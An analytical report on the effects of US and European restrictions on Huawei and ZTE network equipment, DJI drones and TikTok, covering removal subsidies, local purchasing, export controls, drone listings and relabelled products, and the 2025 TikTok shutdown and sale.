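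Carriers that break the programme's rules may have to repay everything they received, but the fines so far have been small. The FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors in, three weeks after giving it an extension. A provider in Utah agreed to pay $11,000 because it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its old equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. Without the destruction rule, a carrier could sell its old radios to somebody the programme doesn't cover. Inspectors visit every carrier at some point to check for this, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026).

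The programme has no comparison group because it was open to nearly every small carrier with the equipment. Mobile radios usually last around ten years, so some carriers would have replaced theirs by now without a subsidy, though perhaps with more Huawei equipment. The programme's main effects were probably to bring removal forward by some years and ensure that the replacements came from other suppliers. In June 2026 the FCC also extended its import ban to older Huawei and ZTE models (Deng 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover legacy gear*), which will make it harder for carriers to keep old networks running with new units.

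### Schools and towns that kept buying

Section 889 doesn't restrict what a school district or a city buys with its own money. To measure how much covered equipment such bodies had bought, Corrigan and colleagues searched GovSpend, a commercial database of public purchasing records, for the names of the five companies. They checked the resulting 10,028 lines from orders and invoices by hand and discarded about a fifth, mostly accessories such as phone cases and camera brackets. The remaining lines made up 5,680 orders, worth $45.2 million, from 1,681 state and local bodies between 2015 and 2021.

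Schools, colleges and universities placed three quarters of the orders. Most buyers bought little, and about half appear only once, but one public university in Michigan spent $15.1 million on Huawei mobile network equipment, a third of the total value. Corrigan and colleagues do not name it, but it is probably Northern Michigan University, which has a project in the federal removal programme and was waiting in early 2026 for steel to build its last three towers. If so, the federal government is paying to remove equipment that another public body bought.

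| Year | Orders | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 510 | 2.7 |
| 2016 | 788 | 7.0 |
| 2017 | 956 | 13.5 |
| 2018 | 1,139 | 8.7 |
| 2019 | 1,029 | 5.0 |
| 2020 | 626 | 6.0 |
| 2021 | 632 | 2.2 |

Orders more than doubled between 2015 and 2018. Congress passed Section 889 in August 2018, and by 2021 orders had fallen by 45%. The section probably caused some of this drop, even though it did not at first bind these buyers. But most of the drop came in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools for much of the year. The section's ban on using federal grants and loans for covered equipment also took effect that year, so the rule then partly applied to many of these buyers. The study has no figures for cameras and radios of other makes, so it can't show whether schools were buying less of everything.

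Relabelling would also make the fall look larger than it was. Dozens of other companies sell Dahua's cameras under their own names, and a search for "Dahua" finds only the orders that include that name. A school that switched from a Dahua camera to the same camera under another brand would count as having stopped buying from Dahua. Corrigan and colleagues call their figures a partial glimpse, because public bodies record purchases inconsistently and GovSpend does not cover all of them.

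Only five states had restricted such purchases on security grounds by October 2022. Two of them, Texas and Georgia, restricted contracts with certain companies but not purchases of their products, so a buyer could avoid the restrictions without intending to. In Texas, a covered agency could not buy a Hikvision camera from Hikvision but could buy the same camera from a local dealer, and dealers handled the vast majority of the orders in the study. Vermont told its agencies in 2019 to stop buying the equipment and phase out what they had. It is the only state without a recorded order, but it had none in the four years before the directive either, so this is not evidence that the directive worked.

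Price explains much of the demand. Corrigan and colleagues found that a basic Hikvision dome camera cost about $90, while similar cameras from Canadian, Japanese and South Korean makers cost more than twice as much. A school buying 200 cameras would pay at least $18,000 more to avoid a risk that federal officials had described only in general terms.

### Britain, Germany and the European Union

European governments had a harder task, because large national operators had built their networks with Huawei equipment. In July 2020 the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove all of it by the end of 2027. Ministers expected this to delay 5G by two to three years and to cost up to £2 billion. Operators also had to remove Huawei equipment from the network core, the central systems that route all traffic, by the end of 2023, a deadline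 that BT missed. For full-fibre broadband, the government capped Huawei's share at 35% instead of requiring complete removal.

Germany's requirements are much weaker. Under a July 2024 agreement, its mobile operators must remove Huawei and ZTE components from the 5G core by the end of 2026, although they had already largely kept them out of it. By the end of 2029 they must also replace the Chinese software that manages the radio network, but they can keep the radios and antennas. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has long warned against Chinese suppliers, estimated in 2022 that these suppliers had provided 59% of Germany's 5G radio equipment. That share could be just as high in 2030 even if every operator complies fully.

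The German agreement may remove much of the risk that somebody in China could shut the network down remotely, because it replaces the management software. It does not address the risk of any hidden functions in the radios, or dependence on Huawei for spare parts.

The European Union has recommended since 2020 that its members restrict high-risk suppliers, but has left the decision to them. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making removal compulsory. Mobile operators would have 36 months to phase out key components from high-risk suppliers after the EU published its list of those suppliers. The deadline would therefore fall in 2029 at the earliest, more than a year after Britain's.

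Much of Europe's first 5G equipment dates from 2019 to 2021 and will be due for replacement around 2030 anyway. A deadline at the end of the decade is therefore much cheaper than the American programme, which paid carriers to scrap working equipment. It also removes less equipment that operators would otherwise have kept, so its main effect will be on what they buy next.

### Why phones suffered more than networks

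These restrictions barely reduced Huawei's global market share. Dell'Oro, a market research firm, estimated that Huawei held roughly 28% to 31% of the global telecoms equipment market every year from 2018 to 2024. That total includes China, which was building 5G faster than any other country and buying most of the equipment from Chinese companies. Outside China, Dell'Oro estimated Huawei's share at about a fifth in 2020 and slightly less in 2021. Huawei also had little business to lose in the United States, where the biggest carriers had never used its equipment on a large scale.

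Export controls, which limit what a company can buy, did far more damage than the measures against network equipment, which limit who will buy from it. ZTE was hit first, in April 2018, when the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying it as punishment for breaking a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations, and it resumed them only after agreeing in June to pay a billion-dollar fine.

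Huawei's turn came in stages. It went onto the Entity List in May 2019, and Google could no longer supply its apps and app store for new Huawei phones. In 2020 the United States extended the controls to chips made abroad with American technology, and from September of that year Huawei could no longer obtain its own advanced chip designs from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei's annual reports give the revenue of its two largest businesses:

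| Revenue (billion yuan) | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network equipment for carriers | 294 | 297 | 303 | 282 |
| Phones and other consumer products | 349 | 467 | 483 | 243 |

Huawei's revenue from carriers fell by 7% in 2021, while its revenue from consumers fell by half. The buyers' bans cannot explain the fall in consumer revenue, because hardly any of them applied to phones people bought for themselves. The timing also helps to separate the effect of Google's withdrawal from that of the loss of chips. Losing Google hurt sales in Europe and elsewhere from 2019, but not in China, where phones don't come with Google's services anyway. Huawei's total consumer revenue still grew by a third that year, and collapsed only after the company lost its chip supply.

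Part of the 2021 fall came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. But Huawei sold Honor because it could not get enough parts for it, so the sale was a result of the controls. The 7% fall in carrier revenue cannot be attributed to the buyers' bans alone. Base stations also need chips, although they need far fewer than phones do and Huawei had stockpiled them. China's operators had also passed the peak of their 5G spending.

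American export controls also contributed to Britain's order to remove Huawei equipment. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks, despite strong American pressure to exclude it. The United States then extended its chip controls, and Britain's cybersecurity agency concluded that it could no longer vouch for equipment that Huawei would have to redesign around other chips. Britain therefore reversed its decision in July.

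The effect on phones has faded as Huawei has found other suppliers. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, and by 2024 its consumer revenue had recovered to 339 billion yuan, still 30% below the 2020 level.

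## DJI drones in police, fire and private fleets

A police department can simply stop flying a drone, whereas carriers needed tower crews and permits to remove Huawei's radios. Finding a substitute is harder. DJI, based in Shenzhen, had about 70% of the world drone market in 2024, according to Gates's *How a DJI Ban Could Impact the Drone Industry*, and police departments complain that American drones cost more and have worse cameras.

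The American restrictions began with the armed forces and took eight years to reach the whole market for new models.

| Date | Measure | Who had to change | What stayed lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Army order to stop flying DJI drones | Army units | Use by everyone else |
| December 2019 | Ban on buying Chinese drones | The Pentagon | Purchases by other agencies |
| January 2020 | Grounding of the Interior Department's fleet | Parks, land and wildlife agencies | Emergency flights, such as over wildfires |
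| December 2022 | Limits on flying Chinese drones | Defence contractors and the Coast Guard | Flights by other private operators |
| April 2023 | Florida's removal order | The state's police, fire and other public agencies | Private use |
| December 2023 | American Security Drone Act | Federal agencies, and from December 2025 their contractors and grant recipients | Purchases with local money |
| December 2025 | Covered List decision | Makers and importers of new foreign models | Sale and use of models already authorised |

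The American Security Drone Act bars the use of federal grants to buy or fly drones from Chinese makers. A sheriff can still buy a DJI drone with county taxes. A department that used to buy drones with its federal grant could also spend the grant on radios and buy the drones with the money it had set aside for radios.

The Covered List decision came from a December 2024 law that gave the security agencies a year to decide whether equipment from DJI and Autel, a smaller Chinese maker, posed an unacceptable risk. Unless the agencies cleared this equipment, the FCC had to list it. On 22 December 2025, a day before the deadline, the FCC (2025) listed every foreign-made drone and critical component. The FCC had never listed a whole category of product before, according to *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. As with earlier listings, models already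 authorised stayed on sale and in use.

The FCC has since narrowed the listing. In January 2026 it exempted drones on a Pentagon list of approved models and drones with at least 65% American content. In June it exempted toys. In July the FCC (2026) extended the January exemptions to the start of 2028 and removed the end date from approvals that the Pentagon grants case by case. DJI cannot avoid the listing by opening an American factory or licensing its designs to an American company, because the listing covers its equipment wherever it is made and also applies to its partners and licensees.

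### A security case without an audit

The finding behind the listing cites possible attacks, unauthorised surveillance and theft of data. Brian Harrell, a former Homeland Security official who warned industry about Chinese drones in 2019, told Gates that the risk is real, especially for companies that run critical infrastructure. A drone that inspects a power station records the station's appearance and layout, and the drone's maker writes the software that handles the recordings.

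DJI asked for an audit by a technical intelligence agency, with a right to reply to the findings, according to ABC News. The agencies did not complete one within the year, DroneDJ (2025) reported. After the FCC added foreign-made drones to its Covered List, DJI complained that nobody had said what information the decision was based on, and pointed to years of earlier reviews by government agencies and independent testers. McNabb (2025) printed DJI's full statement in *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Drones and Components to Covered List*.

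An audit could have settled whether DJI drones send flight records to China today, but not what a future update would do, which was also the German agency's worry about Kaspersky. So a clean result would have only partly answered Harrell. The government also counted dependence on foreign drones as a risk in itself, because that dependence weakens American manufacturers, and no test of a DJI drone could address that. The government's decision covers French drones as well as Chinese ones, so that decision can hardly rest on evidence about DJI's software.

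The Pentagon has kept DJI on its list of Chinese military companies since October 2022. On 14 August 2026 a federal appeals court found "no publicly stated rationale" for the view that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, according to Fan (2026), in *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The ruling was narrower than that headline suggests, because DJI stays on the list while a judge examines the classified evidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. DJI also sued in February 2026 over the FCC's decision.

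### Who flies DJI drones, and who counted them

Federal fleets are the smallest group. The Interior Department's grounding covered about 800 drones, nearly all made in China or containing Chinese parts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has roughly 800,000 drones on its register, so if every Interior drone had been a DJI and had never flown again, national drone use would have fallen by about 0.1%. The register is of little further use because the FAA's published totals separate commercial from recreational registrations but don't show the maker, and a hobbyist can cover any number of drones with one registration.

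The political argument is mostly about state and local police and fire services. DJI is often said to have made 90% of the drones that public safety agencies used in 2020. Setiwaldi (2024) repeats this figure in *DJI's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan*, a briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, which campaigns against companies that supply the Chinese police. Neither side has much reason to look for a lower number, because a high share helps campaigners argue that the country depends on DJI and helps DJI, and the police departments that want to keep its drones, argue that a ban would be ruinous.

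DJI is clearly dominant. DRONERESPONDERS (2019), an association of public safety drone teams, described a French rival as having very limited success against DJI and a Chinese one as failing to establish itself. The association thought established defence companies would never cut their prices and profits enough to suit police budgets.

The evidence lacks a comparable figure from after the restrictions. Even a good one could mislead, because police use of drones is growing so fast. Many departments now send drones to emergency calls ahead of officers, which requires an FAA waiver. The agency granted 976 of these waivers from 2018 to April 2025 and more than 976 others by February 2026, according to *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*. If police fleets doubled from 100 drones to 200 while DJI's share fell from 90% to 60%, the number of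 DJI drones would still rise from 90 to 120.

Police departments have made different choices, even in neighbouring cities. A week before the FCC's deadline, the trade news site DroneXL reported that police in Dublin, Ohio, had chosen DJI, while those in neighbouring Columbus had chosen Skydio, the best-known American maker. Columbus did so without a state order, although it may have been anticipating a federal one. In Kentucky, the Hardin County sheriff's first drone was a DJI that a farm cooperative donated in 2021 to help officers catch teenagers who were destroying crops, according to KrASIA's *DJI to the rescue?* The fleet later grew to five, all DJI. Neighbouring Tennessee bars public agencies from purchasing DJI drones, but a rule worded that way might not prevent them from accepting one as a gift.

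North Dakota passed a law in 2025 to replace more than 300 DJI drones that state agencies were using to watch oil fields, nuclear weapons sites and the Canadian border, according to the Los Angeles Times. That is a tiny number nationally, but the security case against DJI is about sites like these.

Businesses and hobbyists own most of the drones, and until December 2025 almost no rules limited what they could buy. In March 2024, Setiwaldi put DJI's share at over half of all American drone sales and nearly 80% of the consumer market. In July 2026 a news report, *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026), again gave DJI more than half of American sales. Reporters seem to have kept repeating a stock phrase, though DJI's share may have held steady.

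Sales figures from this period would be hard to interpret anyway. PetaPixel's *DJI’s Drones, Both Branded and Disguised, Are Even Closer to a US* (2025) reports that customs officers had been holding up DJI's shipments since 2024, which left the company unable to stock or launch products properly for most of 2025. McNabb adds that DJI kept some of its newest professional models out of the country because it expected restrictions. Because supply was already short in 2025, comparing 2026 with that year to measure the listing's effect would understate the effect of the measures as a whole.

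Counting drones in flight would avoid some of these problems. Dedrone, which sells drone-detection equipment, found that DJI made 83% of the drones it detected in Europe, the Middle East and Asia in 2025, according to Gates. With similar yearly counts for the United States and abroad, the foreign counts would come close to a proper comparison group. Both would still overrepresent drones that fly near airports, prisons and other places that pay for detectors.

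### Florida after the grounding

Florida's rule applied to drones that agencies already owned as well as to new purchases. Police officials asked to keep flying their existing drones until they wore out, according to DroneXL (2023), and the state refused. A lieutenant in the Orange County Sheriff's Office said that if DJI drones had a security problem, somebody should show the police what it was.

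The state later set aside $25 million to help with replacements, at up to $25,000 a drone. Agencies fared very differently, according to DroneXL (2025):

- Broward County's sheriff had to ground a fleet of 63 DJI aircraft, worth $300,000 in all, and could put only three approved drones in their place.
- Orange County, despite the lieutenant's objections, replaced 16 DJI drones with 18 from Skydio. DroneXL estimates the cost at $200,000 to $450,000.
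- Port Richey was still buying replacements in October 2025, two and a half years after the grounding, at $25,000 each.
- Fire departments could not at first apply for the grant at all.

Broward's 63 drones had cost $300,000, or about $4,800 each. The same money would have bought 12 at Port Richey's price. The comparison is a little unfair to the American product, since a $25,000 drone with a thermal camera can do things that a $2,000 one can't, and a department may not need to replace its drones one for one. Still, three drones in place of 63 is a large loss of capacity. DroneXL is a critic of the ban and may have picked examples that support its view.

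The most common figure for Florida's loss is $200 million. OFFICER Magazine's *Compromised Air Space* describes it as the estimated value of the DJI drones that Florida agencies had to retire, but DroneXL had earlier described nearly $200 million as the amount spent on government drones across the state. The retired aircraft alone are very unlikely to have been worth that much, because at Broward's average price $200 million would buy about 42,000 drones, or more than 600 for each of Florida's 67 counties. The total probably includes training, software and other equipment, or it is wrong. DroneXL's figure for replacing the grounded drones is at least $50 million.

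Even so, Florida's rule cut public agencies' use of DJI drones, as intended. The agencies said they wanted to keep their drones, so few would have given them up in 2023 without the order. Almost all of the fall in their use was therefore due to deterrence. Some of the flying moved to Skydio drones and some must have stopped, but the proportions are unknown because nobody has published flight hours from before and after the rule. Private users in Florida could fly DJI drones throughout.

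### Buying early and flying longer

A ban that spares existing models gives people a reason to buy them while they can. When the FCC stopped imports of older Huawei and ZTE models in June 2026, it put the ban into force ten days after official publication because, it said, a longer delay could have led importers to speed up their shipments. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), a notice published three weeks later, restates this reasoning. The short delay didn't entirely solve the problem, since the agency had proposed the ban in March, giving importers three months' warning.

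DJI's customers had a year's warning, from the law of December 2024 to the decision of December 2025. But customs officers held up the drones for much of that year, so buyers who wanted to stock up often found few available. There is no count of how many drones agencies or dealers stockpiled.

Buying a few spares can keep a fleet flying for longer after purchases stop. Suppose a department flies ten DJI drones that last five years each, and two wear out every year. If it can't buy more, it has four left after three years and none after five. If it bought five spares before the deadline, it has nine after three years and five after five. In practice, batteries may be the limit, because they lose capacity even in storage.

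Existing drones also depend on their maker for repairs and software. Owners may keep flying a listed drone, but Inman, Roberson and colleagues (2025) warn in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List* that even a minor change to one could need a new authorisation, which the FCC can't grant. That could block some updates. They also expect some companies to stop supporting equipment in the US. Losing updates and support would push owners to replace their drones at their own expense, though more slowly than a removal order would.

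Confusion about the rules can have the same effect. Within three weeks of the decision, Gates told security managers that they could no longer buy new DJI drones or repair old ones with new DJI parts. But according to the FCC's fact sheet, shops may still import and sell authorised models. A manager who believed Gates's claim would have started looking for a replacement years before the law required one.

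In October 2025 the FCC gave itself the power to stop imports and sales of models it had previously authorised. It first used this power against Huawei, ZTE and three other companies, and DroneXL (2026) pointed out that it could apply the same procedure to every authorised DJI model. In July 2026 the FCC proposed using it against "military-grade" foreign drones, which would include those with thermal cameras or laser scanners, crop sprayers and docking stations. Police use thermal cameras to find missing people at night, and docking stations let a drone take off for an emergency call with no pilot present. Comments closed on 2 September, according to the law firm Akin (2026). TechRadar's *The FCC's drone ban brands ordinary consumer tech as 'military-grade'* reported that 98.6% of respondents opposed the plan and that even Skydio did not fully endorse it. People who comment on drone rules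 mostly own drones, so the percentage is a poor measure of public opinion, but Skydio's reluctance is more surprising. None of the FCC's proposals would stop people from flying drones they already own.

### The same drone under another name

In March 2024 Konrad Iturbe, who tracks DJI's dealings with other companies, showed that the Specta Air, sold by Cogito Tech, was a rebranded DJI Air 3. He then built a system to search FCC applications for signs of DJI's own radio link, and it kept finding more companies, according to DroneXL (2025).

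The FCC's notice of July 2026 names eight companies that it suspects of selling copies of DJI equipment. Seven sell drones or drone parts, and the eighth, Xtra, sells cameras. Much of the evidence comes from hobbyists, including teardown reports, side-by-side videos, Reddit threads and DroneXL articles. There is stronger evidence against three of the companies, which had sent the FCC technical documents that still carried the branding of, or referred to, a company that Congress had singled out, which could only be DJI, Autel or a business tied to them. All eight ignored the FCC's letters. The agency then suspended the codes the companies need to register new products, and proposed to stop imports and sales of their models that it had already approved.

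Most of these products reached the market before December 2025, so avoiding the Covered List was not the only reason for relabelling. A new name could also help a shipment through customs or reduce its tariff, which is how some trade reporters explained Xtra. Whatever the motive, people who bought these drones were using DJI technology, perhaps without knowing it.

The FCC thinks the numbers are small because none of the companies appears in the main industry rankings. This is weak evidence, since the ranking it cites is dated August 2023, seven months before Iturbe exposed the Specta Air. A better argument is that DJI's own models were still legal and easy to recognise, so most buyers who could find one did not need a copy. That argument will no longer hold if the FCC stops sales of the authorised DJI models.

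Anzu Robotics, a Texas company, has used DJI's technology openly. Since 2024 it has sold the Raptor, a drone built in Malaysia to a DJI design under licence. A buyer whose rules barred only drones made in China could therefore still get something very close to a DJI drone. The Covered List closes this route for new models, because it includes companies that have licensing agreements with DJI. Anzu was not among the companies in the July notice.

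The exemption for American-made drones also gives companies a reason to lie about where their drones are made. On 21 July 2026 the FCC began its first proceeding to revoke a drone company's approvals, accusing Odyssey Robot of falsely claiming to produce its drone in the United States.

### What American makers gained

American makers gained some buyers, such as Orange County with its 18 Skydio drones, and may have raised their prices too. Florida state senator Tom Wright said that they had doubled their prices within months, so the $25 million grant would cover only half the cost of replacement. His remark is weaker evidence than a price survey would be. But the grant's design would have done little to hold prices down, since a department that can reclaim up to $25,000 has little reason to bargain for less. Port Richey paid exactly $25,000.

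Investors have responded more clearly than customers. The FCC says that more than $4 billion went to American drone companies and related manufacturers in the seven months after the listing. Its July notice supports a similar claim with a list that includes Zipline, which delivers parcels, and Anduril, which makes weapons. Neither sells much that would replace a police department's DJI drones, and both would have raised money in a boom for military and delivery drones even without the Covered List. Shares in Unusual Machines, a drone company with Donald Trump Jr. on its advisory board, rose the day after the decision, according to PetaPixel's *US Government Bans New DJI and Other Foreign-Made Drones* (2025).

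The gains have been uneven. Red Cat, whose subsidiary Teal Drones makes small military drones, withdrew its revenue forecast for 2026 when it published its third-quarter results, according to DRONELIFE, the trade site that McNabb edits. Sales were still growing, but defence contracts were arriving more slowly than the company had expected.

China also restricts sales to Red Cat and Teal, which it put on its export control list on 22 June 2026 (Tao and Qi, 2026, *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*). Chinese companies may no longer sell them goods with both civilian and military uses, and nobody in any country may pass such goods of Chinese origin on to them. China took similar action against Skydio in October 2024, and Skydio, which had relied on a Chinese battery supplier, rationed its customers to one battery per drone for months.

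American drone makers therefore have to find motors, batteries and cameras outside China while the US government restricts new foreign components unless it has exempted them. Lisa Ellman, who heads the Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group, told a legal conference in November 2025 that its members wanted to stop using Chinese parts but needed time. The alliance is asking Congress for tax incentives for buyers because its members can't yet match DJI's prices.

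## TikTok and the threat of penalties for app stores

TikTok users depend on other companies every day because the app shows nothing unless servers send it videos, whereas the owner of a DJI drone can fly it for years without help from the shop that sold it. American officials feared that China could make ByteDance hand over data about TikTok users or secretly change what they saw.

From 2022, governments removed TikTok from official phones and blocked it on public networks, but people could still use it elsewhere. In 2024, Congress threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines large enough to ruin them.

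### Official phones

Congress ordered TikTok off federal devices in December 2022. Two months later the White House budget office gave agencies 30 days to remove and block the app. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had little left to remove. Its managers told auditors that they had always blocked TikTok on the agency's computers, and they had blocked it on 6,300 phones in October 2022.

The block was incomplete, according to *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2023), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general for the tax agency. Criminal investigators had more than 2,800 phones that could open TikTok's website, and the IRS rejected the auditors' recommendation to block access. If those phones and the 6,300 were nearly all of the agency's phones, about three in ten could still reach the site. About 770 staff and contractors used their own phones for work. The budget office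 told the auditors that the ban covered these phones too, but the IRS replied that it could not control what people did on their own devices.

Compliance with the contractor rule was worse. A second TIGTA audit, *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2024), covered 216 contracts, invitations to bid and contract extensions from the summer of 2023. The clause banning TikTok was missing from 118 of them, including 50 of the 53 extensions, and suppliers that never received it could hardly be expected to check their employees' phones.

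FEDweek's *TikTok, Dating Apps and Sports Betting* describes another audit, which found nearly 12,000 unapproved apps on some 27,000 Postal Service devices in late 2023. The total includes dating and betting apps as well as TikTok.

These audits counted devices that could reach TikTok, or contracts without a clause, but none measured use. An employee whose work phone blocks TikTok usually has a personal phone too, and can use the app there. This may not matter for the government's purpose, since an app on a personal phone can't read files on an official one.

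### Students who switched off the Wi-Fi

Fortune (2022) reported that at least 14 states had banned TikTok from government devices by late December 2022. The number later reached about 30, and the bans extended to at least 26 public universities, according to The Mercury, a student newspaper in Texas. Many universities blocked the app on campus Wi-Fi, which students use on their own phones.

Students could easily get around the block by switching to mobile data or using a VPN, which people have also used to reach blocked chatbots. Clemson University told students in *Campus network and TikTok* (2023) that they could still open the app on their own mobile plans. The main cost was a higher phone bill. "It's just going to become my mom's problem," one student told Alonso (2023) in *Students and Experts Agree*. The Daily Dot described a student whose bill rose because she kept using TikTok, where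 she earned money from brand deals.

Some people did use TikTok less. A journalism student who lived on campus in Austin told Government Technology that she had gone from regular scrolling to about five minutes. A small inconvenience may deter people who open the app out of boredom, but not those who earn money on it. The Mercury polled 50 students, and just over 30% planned to keep using TikTok on other networks. The rest were not necessarily planning to give it up, since some may never have used it.

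A study of 252 female students aged 18 to 24 comes closest to a test, although it covered only one kind of content. *This university's failed TikTok ban revealed a troubling fact* (Petrova, 2025) describes how Strickland, Medina Fernandez and Keel asked the students twice, nine weeks apart, how much they engaged with TikTok videos about restrictive eating. During the study, the university banned the app from its networks and devices. Students who answered the second questionnaire after the ban reported watching about as much of this content as those who answered before it.

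The two groups differed only in when they finished, so each is a reasonable comparison group for the other, though students who finished later may also have been closer to exams. The result rules out a collapse in use, but the students reported their own viewing, and the groups may have been too small to reveal a drop of a few minutes a day.

Yao's Princeton student thesis, *TikTok and Test Scores* (2025), found that Texas's ban raised reading scores in the state's schools, while maths scores barely changed. Yao measured scores rather than viewing, so the result is only indirect evidence about use. A rule about state devices and networks also seems unlikely to have changed what children do in the evening enough to improve their reading.

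TikTok had 93 million monthly American users in September 2020, just after President Trump first tried to ban it by executive order and before courts blocked the order. By early 2025 it had more than 170 million, a rise of about 80% during the years when most states adopted device bans. Growth might have been slightly faster without the bans, but nobody has a comparison group that could show it.

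### Up to $5,000 for each user

The 2024 law, printed in the U.S. Code, made it illegal for app stores and internet hosting providers to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States. The ban would start after 270 days, on 19 January 2025, unless ByteDance had sold the app by then. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and cannot use it against individual users. After the ban began, people who already had the app could lawfully keep using it, but it would work only if a company broke the law by hosting it.

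Removing the app from stores stops new downloads and updates, much as the Covered List stops new drone models. A ban on hosting also disrupts use by people who already have the app, because the app needs servers to work.

A company that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app because of the breach. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) put the number of American users at over 170 million, so the largest possible fine was:

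170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850 billion

The law firm Pillsbury calculated a maximum fine of $750 billion from an earlier count of 150 million users. A store would owe the fine only for users who downloaded or updated the app through it, but phones often update apps automatically, so the fine could cover most of the store's TikTok users within a few weeks. A store that served half of TikTok's users would risk $425 billion, more than Apple's revenue of $391 billion in its 2024 financial year. Even for one million users, the maximum would be $5 billion.

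Courts were unlikely to impose such a sum. But even a one in ten thousand chance of the full fine would mean an expected loss of $42.5 million for the store with half the users, over a single app that most of its customers had already installed.

### From the ruling to the app's return

The Supreme Court upheld the law on Friday, 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect. Tech Policy Press (2025) reported that President Biden would not enforce the law during the one day of his term that remained after it took effect. TikTok replied that this was too vague and that it would have to shut down unless the government gave its suppliers a definite assurance.

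| Date (Eastern time) | Event | Could existing users open TikTok? | Could new users download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | The Supreme Court upholds the law | Yes | Yes |
| 18 January, about 22:30 | TikTok shuts down its American service; the app leaves Apple's and Google's stores | No | No |
| 19 January, about 12:30 | TikTok starts to restore service after assurances from Trump | Gradually | No |
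| 20 January | Trump takes office and suspends enforcement for 75 days | Yes | No |
| 13 February | Apple and Google restore the app | Yes | Yes |

Users who opened the app on Saturday night saw the message "A law banning TikTok has been enacted in the U.S.", according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service that phones use to look up internet addresses. Tomé (2025), in *TikTok ban takes hold*, reported that look-ups on this service for TikTok and other ByteDance apps fell by as much as 85% from a week earlier. The remaining look-ups did not necessarily come from people using the apps, because an installed app can keep trying to reach a server that is off.

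Service returned after about 14 hours. By midday on Monday, look-ups were only 14% below their level a week earlier, though the comparison is imprecise because the inauguration and a public holiday both fell on that Monday.

TikTok was missing from the app stores for almost four weeks, but this had far less effect on use because most people who wanted the app already had it. The people locked out were mainly new users and those who bought a new phone. If Americans replace their phones every three years, about 2.4% of TikTok's American users, or roughly 4 million people, would have done so in those 26 days. Some of them could still watch in a web browser, and from early February TikTok let Android users download the app from its own website.

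### Why the hosts returned before the stores

Oracle and Akamai, which stored and delivered TikTok's videos, resumed work on Sunday, relying on a social media post in which Trump promised that companies that kept TikTok running would face no liability. The law was already in force, and the two companies broke it for almost a day before Trump became president and could decide whether to enforce it.

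The first executive order didn't satisfy Apple and Google, which waited for a firmer assurance. It is doubtful that the law allowed the order's 75-day delay, although Middle Tennessee State University's *TikTok v. Garland* describes it as a reprieve under the law. The law permits one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certifies to Congress that a sale is well advanced and that binding agreements are in place. Trump made no such certification and instead told the Attorney General not to enforce the law. A president can withdraw such an instruction, and the government normally has five years to sue for a civil penalty. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a successor could have sued over the events of January 2025 until January 2030.

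Apple restored the app after the new Attorney General, Pam Bondi, wrote to promise that the company would face no fines, according to a Politico report quoted by Tan in *AG/DOJ Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166 Application of PAFACA Act to TikTok*. The Department of Justice went further in a letter to Google, writing that it was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claim against Google for the period from 19 January to 5 April. If that waiver is valid, a later president can't revive the claims.

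Lawfare listed ten companies that received such letters, including Amazon, Microsoft, T-Mobile and the television maker LG. The list gives a sense of how many companies could plausibly have been liable for one app.

Oracle and Akamai probably resumed service before Apple and Google did because they had more to lose by waiting. TikTok paid them to run its service, and if they had refused, the app would have stayed offline and they would have lost a large customer. Oracle may also have been interested in a sale, since it later became one of the new owners. Apple and Google lost only some commission and a little goodwill by waiting, because the app still worked on phones that already had it. The size of the possible fine doesn't explain the difference. Akamai has annual revenue of about $4 billion, so a fine for one million users could have ruined it just as a fine for 170 million could. Google's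 YouTube competes with TikTok, but Apple has no such app and waited just as long, so rivalry isn't needed to explain the delay.

The letters may not settle whether the companies are liable. The Department of Justice said in a letter that it could give up the claims because the Attorney General controls all federal litigation. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, called the administration's position a radical theory that lets a president cancel Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they are inconvenient. If a court agreed with him, the letters could give the companies no protection. The companies can also face lawsuits that do not depend on the Attorney General. Savage reported that Tony Tan, the software engineer who had obtained the letters, was suing Google's parent company for board records about its decision to restore the app.

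### A year of postponements and a sale

Trump had suspended the law three times by July 2025, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok*. He suspended it twice more in September, the last time until 23 January 2026, so the law went unenforced for just over a year.

The sale closed on 22 January 2026. A new American company took over users' data, content moderation and the recommendation system. Oracle, Silver Lake (an investment firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment fund) each hold 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% stake that by itself makes a company foreign-controlled under the law. It also kept TikTok's American advertising and shopping business.

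The law bars continued cooperation over the recommendation algorithm, and the new company planned to retrain ByteDance's algorithm on American data. Whether that ends the cooperation depends on how much ByteDance still helps. Trump had already declared that the arrangement met the law's requirements, and only the Attorney General could have challenged it.

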